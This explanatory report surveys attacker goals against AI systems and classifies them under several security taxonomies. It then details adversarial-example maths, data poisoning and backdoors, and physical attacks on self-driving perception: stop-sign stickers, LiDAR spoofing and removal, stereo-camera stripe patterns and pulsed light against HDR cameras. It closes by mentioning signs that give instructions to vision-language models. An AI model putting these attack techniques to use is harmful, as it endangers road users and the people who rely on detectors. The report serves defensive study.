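# Attacker goals against AI systems: causing malfunction, evading AI detection, and eroding operator trust

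## The three goals and the terms needed to discuss them

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make the system give an output that suits the attacker and not the people who run it. Research on such attacks mostly concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. The attacker's goal is separate from the method of attack, and it determines what the attack has to achieve.

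An AI alarm that checks a building's security footage for guns could face attackers with three different goals. One wants the alarm to go off over a harmless person so that armed police arrive and somebody gets hurt, and may need only a single convincing error. Another is carrying a real gun past the cameras and needs an error that nobody notices. A third wants the owner to switch the alarm off for good, and is willing to set it off every night until the owner gets tired of the false alarms and does so.

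### Comiter's list

Marcus Comiter sorted attacks by these same goals in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper for Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. He called them "cause damage", "hide something" and "degrade faith in a system".

His examples are illustrations, not recorded incidents. To cause damage, an attacker makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for another sign and drive into other vehicles and pedestrians. To hide something, an attacker makes a social network's filter miss terrorist propaganda, which then spreads. To degrade faith in a system, an attacker makes a video-based alarm classify a stray cat or a tree blowing in the wind as a threat. After repeated false alarms, the operator (the person or organisation that runs the system and can override it or switch it off) takes the alarm offline.

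Comiter extends the cat example by noting that once the alarm is off, a real intruder can get in unseen. Wearing down the operator's trust can therefore be a step toward hiding something, although an attacker who only wants to disable a surveillance system would stop once it was shut down.

Comiter also defines an AI attack as manipulation whose "end goal" is to make the system malfunction. This definition is loose, because the system malfunctions in all three of his examples: the car misreads the sign, the filter passes the propaganda, and the alarm reports the cat. The examples differ in what the attacker gains from the malfunction.

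### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labeling a picture as a stop sign or a speed-limit sign. A detector has the narrower task of determining whether a particular thing is present, such as a gun in a video frame or malware in a file. Both usually start by computing a score, which is higher the more closely the input matches patterns the model learned in training. The detector raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

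A detector produces a miss (or false negative) when it fails to report something that is there, and a false alarm (or false positive) when it reports something that is not there. For a given model, raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

A false gun alarm at a Baltimore County school shows how this works without an attacker. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a commercial system that the county's public schools run on their cameras, flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School. The alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to the students' later legal complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. A 95% threshold would have suppressed that alert, but also any alert for a real gun that scored 92%. Omnilert deliberately accepts more false alarms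 to avoid missing guns. In a statement quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the company said its system sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome.

That choice produces many alerts. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the software covers 9,500 cameras, that staff have received thousands of alerts since the district bought it in 2023, and that fewer than 1% of those alerts required a call to the police. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false alarms a day. If he is right, each camera gives a false alarm about once every two years, which sounds very accurate. The false alarms still add up because there are so many cameras, and they outnumber real detections because guns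 are so rare. For the same reason, a score of 90% does not mean a 90% chance that there is a gun.

The opposite error, a miss, can happen without any fault in the model. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a schoolmate while an Omnilert system was running. Omnilert said he had not brandished the gun within view of the cameras running the detection software (Undark, *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). By that account, the model never received an image of the gun. Someone who wants to get a weapon past such a system can exploit gaps in its coverage instead of fooling the AI.

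### Input attacks and poisoning

Attackers who target the model have two main routes. One is an input attack, in which they change what a trained model receives so that its output changes. Examples include putting tape on a stop sign and adding a faint pattern to a photograph before uploading it. The attack doesn't alter the model, which may perform very well on every ordinary test.

In a poisoning attack, attackers corrupt the training data or the model so that the finished system misbehaves. In Comiter's toy example, a face-recognition lock should admit Alice and reject Bob, but an attacker replaces some of the training pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob, and the lock then opens for Bob. Attackers can also tamper with the training procedure, or break into a computer and replace the file that contains the finished model.

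*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model on everything it handles from poisoning that affects a few chosen inputs. It also describes backdoors, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger pattern that the attacker planted in training. An attacker who wants to get one thing past a detector would prefer a backdoor or a few chosen failures, since ordinary testing may show nothing wrong. General degradation suits an attacker who wants people to stop using the system, and it tends to show up in the operator's performance figures.

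### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest explanation of why an alteration that a person would hardly notice can change a model's output. The explanation works for the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A gun detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and raises an alert when the total exceeds 0.5. A picture of a man with a gun scores 0.7. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.004, about one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening the others. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.00004, but all 10,000 together lower it by 0.4, to 0.3. The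 detector no longer raises an alert, although the picture looks the same to a human viewer.

In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Images have many pixels, so n is large and even a tiny ε can move the score a lot. The direction of each change matters just as much. If the attacker had picked each pixel's direction at random, the shifts would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.004 instead of 0.4. This is why a model can cope well with random noise and still fail against a chosen pattern.

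The effect is easy to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of ordinary examples. After they altered each pixel in the direction that most increased the model's error, by an amount that left the digits readable to people, it erred on 99%. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives a worked example in which altering the input raises the probability of a class, computed from the model's score, from 12% to 82%. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds the condition that the change must flip the model's answer without flipping the true one. If the model's answer and the true answer each follow a linear rule, this is possible when the input lies further from the true boundary than from the model's.

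Modern neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by tracing how a network's output changes between an ordinary image and its altered version. The path between the two crossed many separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. The sum above therefore shows fairly well how many small changes accumulate, but it probably doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail. Researchers have not agreed on a full explanation. Another proposal, which Vassilev and colleagues mention and which resembles Comiter's talk of "brittle" patterns, is that models rely on image features that predict the right label well but mean nothing to people.

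An attacker facing a security camera cannot edit individual pixels and must instead alter the object in a way that still works when photographed. Comiter notes that the camera can destroy fine detail, so physical attacks may need larger, coarser patterns.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the example had to know the model's weights to push each pixel in the harmful direction. This is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, and that white-box attacks are studied mainly to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model but may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows a network's design but not its weights.

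Comiter describes what attackers can do as their access shrinks. Those who have the model can compute an attack with textbook methods. Those who have only the training data can train a copy of the model and compute the attack on that, and those without the data can collect a similar dataset. If the model is available as an online service, attackers can use its answers in place of the model and the data. Attackers with none of these can use trial and error, such as uploading variants of a banned image until one stays up. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods that rely only on a model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to get an input misclassified.

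In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an attack on one model and uses it against another that they cannot inspect. This works because different models trained for the same task tend to make overlapping mistakes, but the attack is less effective against the second model. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, a network misread 89.4% of the altered images when the researchers computed the alterations from that kind of network, and 40.9% when they computed them from a second network trained to resist such attacks.

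Security engineers write such assumptions down in a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, resources and limits. The gun alarm needs a different threat model for each of its three attackers.

### Goal, technique and effect

An attacker's goal is the outcome they want in the world. The technique is how they pursue it, and the effect is what the AI system does as a result. The cases in the table, taken from Comiter and from Vassilev and colleagues, show that neither the technique nor the effect determines the goal.

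| Case | Technique | Effect | Goal it would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape or stickers on a stop sign | Input attack | The car's model reads a different sign | Causing damage |
| Specially printed eyeglass frames | Input attack | Face recognition fails to match the wearer, or matches someone else | Hiding something |
| A pattern that makes an alarm report cats | Input attack | False alarms | Eroding trust |
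| Spam full of words from legitimate mail, which enters a filter's training data | Poisoning | The filter blocks legitimate mail | Eroding trust |

Researchers usually call an input attack an "evasion attack", whatever the attacker's goal. Vassilev and colleagues define evasion as altering a sample so that the model assigns it to a class of the attacker's choice, and they include the road-sign stickers, the eyeglass frames and disguised malware. But only some of these attackers are trying to evade anything; someone who puts stickers on a stop sign, for example, is not trying to get past the car. Comiter's term, "input attack", avoids this confusion and allows "evading detection" to refer to a goal.

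Inferring an attacker's goal from the effect is harder still. At Kenwood High, the district's safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The principal, who according to The Banner had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and officers with guns drawn detained four teenagers. In November 2026 students sued, and CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that they want a court to bar the schools from using Omnilert until training and protocols improve. One false alarm, with no attacker involved, led to both the kind of harm a malicious prankster might want and a demand to stop using the system. The cause of the error is also disputed. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand.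 If somebody had staged the scene, the alert alone would not have been enough to show that, or to show what they hoped to gain.

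## How security taxonomies classify attacker goals

Computer-security specialists usually classify attacks by which property of a system the attacker violates. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the system's information. Integrity means nobody can improperly alter the system or its data, and availability means authorised people can use the system when they need it. Someone who steals a school's security footage violates confidentiality, someone who edits the footage violates integrity, and someone who cuts the power to the cameras violates availability.

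Researchers who study attacks on machine learning adopted these properties but redefined integrity and availability, so taxonomies differ in where they place the goals on Comiter's Belfer Center list.

### Barreno's three axes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, used the example of an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and flags break-ins. They sorted attacks along three axes:

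- Influence: a causative attack alters the training process, which most researchers now call poisoning. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished model, through altered inputs or by probing it for information.
- Specificity: the attacker may need an error on one particular input, or may be happy with any error of the right kind.
- Security violation: an integrity attack makes the detector miss intrusions. An availability attack causes so many errors, both misses and false alarms, that the system becomes effectively unusable.

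They added that an attacker may use an availability attack to force the administrator to disable the detector. The idea of attacking a system until its operator gives up on it therefore predates Comiter's list by at least thirteen years.

Four years later, in *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tied each violation more closely to one kind of error. They treat misses as integrity violations because a miss lets an attacker reach what the detector is supposed to protect. They treat false alarms as availability violations because they block normal activity that the detector should leave alone. If a spam filter blocks a customer's order, for example, the shop can't access the order, even if the filter is running as fast as ever.

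They illustrated the combinations with a spam filter:

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: the user can't get at real mail |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker influences training | Harmless messages that share words with a planned spam teach the filter to accept it | Spam padded with ordinary words teaches the filter to block ordinary mail |
| The attacker only chooses inputs | The spammer rewords or disguises the message | The spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and a flood of bounces and angry replies buries the victim's real mail |

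The forged-sender example doesn't fool the filter. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this type against the learning part of a system, and suspected that attackers have easier ways to deny service without changing the training data. Comiter's example of an alarm that reports stray cats would belong in the same cell, since the attacker changes the camera's input to cause false alarms.

Attackers with different purposes can use the same availability attack. Barreno and colleagues built a poisoning attack that makes SpamBayes, a real spam filter, block legitimate mail. They suggested that a spammer could use such an attack to get users to disable the filter and so see the spammer's advertisements. An unscrupulous business owner could use one to stop a competitor from receiving orders. The spammer needs users to lose confidence in the filter, but the business owner would prefer that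 the competitor keep trusting it.

### What the attacker gains and what it costs

The 2010 paper also models an attack as a game in which the defender chooses a learning method and the attacker chooses data. The defender's total loss is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all inputs, where x is an input, f(x) is the detector's answer and y is the right answer. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses.

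The attacker's goal determines which errors matter most. Someone smuggling a gun past an AI alarm only needs it to report "no gun" on the frames that show that gun. Someone trying to wear out the alarm's owner gains a little from every false alarm. The formula fits the smuggler better because it adds up separate errors and has no term for the owner switching the alarm off.

The 2006 paper calculates how much effort an integrity attack would take when the attacker wants a detector to accept one particular intrusion. The detector, which is deliberately simple, accepts any traffic within a distance R of the average of its training data and retrains on whatever it accepts. The attacker plants traffic at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the intrusion, and each planted item pulls the average toward the intrusion.

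If the detector starts with N legitimate items, the first planted item moves the average by R/(N+1), the next by R/(N+2), and so on. The steps shrink because each new item counts for less in a larger average. Adding up the steps shows that moving the region by D times its radius R takes at least N × (e^D − 1) planted items, where e is about 2.718. With 1,000 legitimate items, the attacker needs about 1,700 items to move the region by one radius and about 6,400 to move it by two. The calculation leaves out new legitimate traffic, which would make the attack harder. The paper has no matching formula for making an administrator disable the detector, which would depend on the administrator's patience as well as on the data.

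### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey of the field, built on Barreno's scheme and described attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge covers the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Capability covers what the attacker can change and under what constraints. A malware author, for example, can only make changes that leave the malware working.

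Their account of the goal adds privacy violation and error specificity to the 2006 and 2010 schemes. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts private information about the system, its users or its data. This category restores confidentiality, which Barreno's axes had left out. Error specificity describes whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or will accept any.

Suppose a car's sign classifier gives a stop sign a score of 0.6 for "stop", 0.3 for "yield" and 0.1 for "speed limit". An attacker who will accept any error tries to make the highest wrong score exceed the score for "stop" by as much as possible, within a limit on how much the image may change. That usually means pushing the image toward "yield", which has the second-highest score. But a car may still slow down for a yield sign, so an attacker who wants a crash might need "speed limit", which has a lower score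 and will probably take a larger change. If a detector only answers "gun" or "no gun", someone hiding a gun has only one wrong answer to aim for, so causing any error is the same as causing a particular one.

Biggio and Roli then treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The best change available to the attacker is the one that maximises a function A, which measures how well the attack serves the goal given what the attacker knows. In principle A could measure an operator's loss of trust, but their formulas for altered inputs use the classifier's scores.

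They also arrange attacks in a grid by the attacker's goal and capability. For attackers who control only the inputs, the grid lists evasion under integrity and model theft under privacy, but has only a dash under availability, where the stray-cat attack would go. Their definition of an integrity violation also fits a car crash poorly, because it describes evading detection without disrupting normal operation.

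### The NIST categories

Vassilev and colleagues use the heading "Attacker Goals and Objectives" in the NIST taxonomy, but they explain that they classify goals by the system property the attacker seeks to violate. For predictive AI, which includes classifiers and detectors, they define three violations:

- An availability breakdown is deliberate interference that disrupts other people's or programs' timely and reliable access to the system's services.
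- An integrity violation is deliberate interference that makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce outputs that suit the attacker.
- A privacy compromise is the unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information, such as training data or a model's weights.

For generative AI, such as chatbots, the taxonomy adds the goal of misuse, in which an attacker gets around the protections developers build in to prevent harmful uses. Its index also has an entry for supply-chain attacks, which describes a route into a system but does not specify the attacker's goal.

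Under these definitions, causing a malfunction and evading detection are both integrity violations, because in each case the system produces a wrong output that suits the attacker. For example, a vision system misreads a stop sign, or a detector classifies malware as harmless.

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate category for eroding trust, so the classification depends on the technique. If an attacker alters inputs to cause false alarms, the attack is evasion, which the taxonomy lists only under integrity. If the attacker poisons the training data so that the detector gives false alarms on everything, the attack is an availability breakdown. In the 2010 scheme, both would be availability attacks, because Barreno and colleagues consider how a false alarm affects the people and traffic behind the detector. Vassilev and colleagues consider the AI system's own output, so they treat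 a false alarm that the attacker chose like any other wrong output.

This suits NIST's purpose of standardising terminology and matching attacks with defences. A model that can read a stop sign covered in stickers is safer regardless of who put them there. The categories are also morally neutral, so a dissident and a burglar who fool the same face-recognition camera both commit an integrity violation. Comiter writes of "malicious" goals, but he notes that people under autocratic governments may attack AI surveillance to protect themselves, much as they use the anonymity network Tor.

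### Tactics and techniques in ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It separates tactics, which describe what an attacker is trying to do, from techniques, which describe how. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. Many are intermediate steps, such as reconnaissance or stealing passwords, but two are close to the attacker goals Comiter describes.

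Defense Evasion covers attackers trying to avoid detection by AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors. This is narrower than "hide something", since a social network's propaganda filter isn't really security software. The Evade AI Model technique is broader. It covers any altered data that stops a model from correctly identifying its contents, as well as fake faces or voices that fool a model expecting real ones.

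The Impact tactic covers attackers who want to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy" AI systems and data. Three techniques describe ways of wearing down confidence or wasting people's time:

- Erode AI Model Integrity: attackers feed the model inputs that degrade its performance, so that confidence in it falls over time. The victim may waste money trying to fix the system and doing its work by hand.
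- Spamming AI System with Chaff Data: attackers send junk that increases the number of detections, and analysts waste time reviewing them. The entry also covers flooding AI agents with minor events or actions that a person has to review.
- Erode Dataset Integrity: attackers corrupt part of a dataset to make it less useful and less trusted, and its users waste resources correcting it.

MITRE also grades each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized. It grades Erode AI Model Integrity as realized and Erode Dataset Integrity as demonstrated. Chaff, the closest match for Comiter's barrage of false alarms, has the lowest grade, feasible.

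According to the catalogue, an attacker may design the same kind of altered input either to evade a model or to erode its integrity. The catalogue can therefore separate two purposes that NIST's integrity category combines. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists attacks on defenders' trust as a separate way to target machine learning. For example, an attacker could make a system label legitimate files as malware.

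Physical damage fits less well in ATLAS. The nearest technique is External Harms, which is divided into financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, harm to users and theft of intellectual property. None of their descriptions mentions physical injury, although hitting a pedestrian because a car's AI system was deceived would presumably fall under one of them.

The table shows the closest match for each goal.

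| Scheme | Causing damage | Hiding something | Eroding trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Integrity if the detector misses a danger, availability if it blocks something needed | Integrity | Availability |
| Biggio and Roli | Usually integrity, often with a specific error | Integrity | Availability, but only through poisoning |
| NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues | Usually integrity violation | Integrity violation | No category: integrity or availability, depending on the technique |
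| ATLAS, by MITRE | Impact; External Harms | Defense Evasion; Evade AI Model | Impact; Erode AI Model Integrity |

### Overlaps and gaps in the three-part list

Comiter's categories also overlap. He defines every attack as aiming at a malfunction, so his first goal, causing damage through a malfunction, could cover the other two. For example, propaganda that gets past a filter does damage, and so does a burglary after the owner has switched off the alarm.

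The goals are easier to tell apart by what the attacker gains from the error and whether that gain depends on someone noticing it. Barreno and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2010, writing that users who detect a failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, while an undetected failure can be even riskier.

The list omits theft. A thief may copy a model by training another model on its answers to many queries, or may work out whether a particular person's medical record was in the training data. Both kinds of theft depend on the model answering as usual, so they fall outside Comiter's definition of an attack.

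Comiter's list also omits misuse. Someone who gets a chatbot to write phishing messages despite its safeguards wants a useful answer from it. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or email to take control of an AI agent wants to use the agent's access to files and accounts. Comiter was writing in 2019, before such agents were in wide use. An attacker may also just want to run up the victim's computing bill, which ATLAS calls Cost Harvesting.

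Profit is harder to classify because a spammer, a model thief and a business owner blocking a rival's orders all want money but need different things from the AI system. Adding profit as a fourth goal would create another overlap and do little to help predict which errors to expect.

NIST and ATLAS are better for a full inventory of attacks. The short list works best for systems that recognise or detect something and that a person can overrule or switch off. It helps a defender work out which errors the attacker needs, how many, and whether anyone has to notice them. NIST's integrity category covers both a smuggler hiding a gun from a camera and a vandal altering a stop sign, but the smuggler may have only one chance to get past the camera, while the vandal can leave the sign up all day and wait for one car to misread it.

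## How an attacker makes a self-driving system malfunction

A vandal who alters a stop sign can cause a crash only if the model that reads the sign misidentifies it and the rest of the car's software acts on the mistake. Other attackers want different malfunctions, such as a car stopping for no reason and blocking the road, or a robotaxi taking its passenger to the wrong place.

### The driving pipeline

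Most self-driving systems work in stages. An attacker without access to the car's computers can still influence most of these stages by changing the car's surroundings.

| Stage | What it does | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras record images, and LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses | Shine lasers or pulsed light at the sensor |
| Detection | Models find and label vehicles, people, signs and lanes | Put patches or paint on signs, roads or vehicles |
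| Tracking and localisation | Software links detections over time and estimates where the car is | Keep an error going until the software accepts it |
| Planning | Software chooses the route, the next manoeuvre and the exact path | Place ordinary objects where the planner's rules make the car stop |
| Control | Software turns the path into steering, throttle and braking | Little directly, but errors from earlier stages arrive here |

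Self-driving software tracks objects across camera frames, which makes brief errors much less useful to an attacker. If a patch hides a pedestrian in one frame, the software can use the previous frame to keep track of the pedestrian. An attacker who wants a crash usually has to keep the pedestrian hidden for many frames in a row, while the car gets closer and its view of the patch changes.

Some newer systems merge several stages into one model. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which one model uses camera images, GPS targets and the car's speed to predict the points the car should drive through next. A conventional controller then steers toward those points. An attacker tries to move the predicted points, and may not need to make the model mislabel anything.

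### Hiding, appearing and altering attacks

A hiding attack makes a self-driving system miss a real object, an appearing attack makes it detect an object that isn't there, and an altering attack makes it mistake one object for another. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, links these attacks to different kinds of harm. A car that misses an obstacle may crash into it. A car that detects a false obstacle may brake hard, which can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, or it may stay stopped at a green light and hold up traffic. An altering attack can cause either kind of harm. For example, a car that mistakes another sign for a stop sign may stop needlessly.

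In the best-known altering attack, from 2018, researchers used stickers to make a classifier misread a stop sign. They tested only the classifier, not a car using its output. Ismail argues in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) that such attacks have a limited effect in practice, because a car that misses the sign will still detect cross traffic and brake.

The "dirty road" attack of 2021 targeted steering instead. It used patches that looked like dirt on the road surface to mislead the software that keeps a car centred in its lane, so the car drifted sideways. Radar and LiDAR are less help here because they may not pick up lane markings.

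### Designing a patch that works on the road

A patch that fools a model in one photograph may fail when the car is a few metres closer or the sun goes behind a cloud. Attackers therefore choose the patch that works best on average over many conditions:

minimise over δ: E[ L( f( t( x ⊙ (1 − m) + δ ⊙ m ) ), y* ) ]

- x is a photograph of the scene without the patch, and δ is the patch, given as the colour of each of its pixels.
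- m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the expression keeps the scene outside the patch and replaces it inside.
- t is a randomly chosen change in viewing angle, distance or lighting.
- f is the model, and y* is the output the attacker wants.
- L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from y*. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to y*.
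- E is the average over many photographs and many changes t.

Suppose one patch gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.99 up close but 0.01 from far away, and another gives it 0.6 at both distances. With natural logarithms, the first patch has losses of 0.01 and 4.61, which average 2.31. The second has a loss of 0.51 at both distances, so the attacker would choose it even though it works less well up close. For a hiding attack, L can be the detector's score for the object, which the attacker tries to minimize.

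Sun and colleagues go further and design patches for the worst case. One optimisation improves the patch while another looks for small changes to the background and the other sensor readings that make it fail. The loss still measures only the model's output, not the effects of the car's tracking software, other sensors or emergency brakes, so a patch with a very low loss may not cause a crash.

In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) designed an appearing attack that uses a distorted road painting, much like three-dimensional street art, to look like a solid car to an approaching vehicle's camera. They tuned it on one object detector and tested it on four others in a driving simulator. The painting began to fool the detectors when the vehicle was within about 10 metres, which left roughly half a second to react at 30 to 40 miles per hour. Because no car is actually there, the danger comes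 from braking hard with traffic behind.

Their geometry also determines how large the painting must be. If the camera is at height H and the false object has width w and height h at distance d, the painting must be d × h / (H − h) long and w × H / (H − h) wide at its far end. With a camera 2 metres up, a false car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high at 8 metres needs a painting 24 metres long and over 7 metres wide, or about two lanes. The attack suits cars that rely on a single camera, because a LiDAR would measure a flat road.

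### LiDAR spoofing

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) fires laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections. The distance is c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the reflection returns. A reflection from 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor records a point at 15 metres. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor treats the false pulse as a reflection because it comes in through the same channel as real ones.

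An attacker who injects enough false points can create a false obstacle. Early experiments injected a few hundred points. The best later attack controlled about 7,000, or 99% of the points across an 83-degree field of view, according to *SLAMSpoof* (2025).

Attackers can also remove real objects from a sensor's data. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes sending strong false echoes that appear to come from closer than the sensor's minimum range. The sensor keeps only the strongest echo and then discards it as too close, so the weaker echo from the real object is lost too.

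Most early tests used stationary or very slow targets. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that finds a vehicle's LiDAR with an infrared camera and keeps a laser pointed at it. The device could aim at a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. Their removal attack, which hides an obstacle from the LiDAR, succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance at that speed. If the obstacle reappears then, the car has 1.2 seconds before hitting it. They also tested the removal attack on a vehicle controlled by real driving software, but at 5 km/h.

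Some newer LiDARs make spoofing harder by varying the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting the next pulse. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in a pattern and rejecting echoes that don't match it. The pattern is simple, so an attacker who fires pulses fast enough can match it by chance. Sato and colleagues used partial knowledge of the scan timing to fire faster without overheating their laser, and removed over 96% of the points in the target area despite fingerprinting. A more complex pattern would either need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or leave less power for measuring distant objects.

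Another defence is to compare LiDAR with a second sensor. In Duke University's *WARNING*, Duke researcher Spencer Hallyburton says he considers stereo cameras a more reliable check. He adds that no software has been validated well enough to decide whether the cameras and LiDAR disagree, or what the car should do if they do.

False laser points can also mislead a car about its own position, since many cars locate themselves by matching LiDAR scans to a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made this attack work in cities and indoors, where earlier versions often failed because landmarks were plentiful. The paper's defence compares the LiDAR position estimate with data from the car's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't depend on light. It detected the attacks and reduced the position error. Inertial estimates drift over time, so they are better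 for checking sudden jumps in position than gradual shifts.

### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

A stereo system has two cameras side by side and estimates distance from how far an object shifts between their images. The distance is F × B / d, where F is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With F = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.2 metres, a shift of 20 pixels means the object is 10 metres away.

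The software finds the shift by searching for the part of the right image that best matches a given part of the left one. In a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels, shifts of 15, 20 and 25 pixels all match about equally well. The object could be 13.3, 10 or 8 metres away, and the software may choose the wrong distance.

Sara Rampazzi's team tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models and found this weakness in all of them, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Fences and other ordinary striped objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

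Rampazzi's team reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough to make a self-driving system malfunction, but not every small pattern works. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres from the cameras, and its estimated distance was 7.1 metres. Because that estimate was nearly correct, the attack needed a more carefully structured pattern.

An attacker who wants a crash needs to make an obstacle seem farther away or vanish. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a printed camouflage that covers an object's surface and makes its estimated depth blend into the background. In tests, the camouflage caused driving software to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. An attacker can also use light alone. *DoubleStar* describes projecting light from two sources to create false obstacles, which worked on two commercial stereo cameras.

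The Florida team's defence for conventional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing a wrong match. For AI systems, the team changed the models instead of training them on more striped pictures. The team tested its approach in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed test site. These defences target repeated patterns, so they may not help against light beams.

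### Pulsed light against HDR cameras

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging to capture scenes with both bright and dark areas. They take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, using the short ones for bright areas and the long ones for dark areas. Merging works only if the lighting stays about the same from one exposure to the next.

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) violated that assumption with a pulsing light. In one commercial sensor, the exposures last about 0.8, 6 and 50 milliseconds, so a brief flash can easily fall within the long exposure and miss the short one. The exposures then no longer match, and merging them can produce an image much too dark or too bright. The attacker doesn't need to know the camera's exact timing.

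The effect varied a lot between cameras. The pulses made half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro at least 80% darker than under steady light, and did the same to about a third of the frames from a home security camera. Several other cameras produced brighter images. The pulses also cut brightness by at least half in 27% of frames from a camera that wasn't using HDR, so HDR merging probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

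Domeke and colleagues tested the attack on a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car with the light 3 metres in front of it. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. OpenPilot normally displayed a red blocked path when an object was in the way, but during the attack it displayed no path. The researchers couldn't observe the software's internal decisions, so the test doesn't show whether a moving car would have braked or hit the cone.

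Distance and daylight both weaken the attack. In simulation, the strongest light cut image brightness by 80% at night from 4 metres away, but changed it by less than 4% in daytime. The effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres. A car at 60 km/h covers that distance in 0.6 seconds, so an attacker at the roadside would have little time.

As a defence, Domeke and colleagues wrote software that discards an exposure that doesn't match the others. It caught the bad exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and cut the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. But they tested it only on three-exposure images with a corrupted long exposure, and discarding that exposure can lose detail in dark areas. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per image, while a camera recording 30 frames per second produces one every 33 milliseconds. Camera makers would probably have to build a faster version into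 their own software.

### Written signs that give orders

Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can help a car handle unusual situations by reasoning about the scene. Because these models can read, an attacker can give them instructions by holding up a sign.

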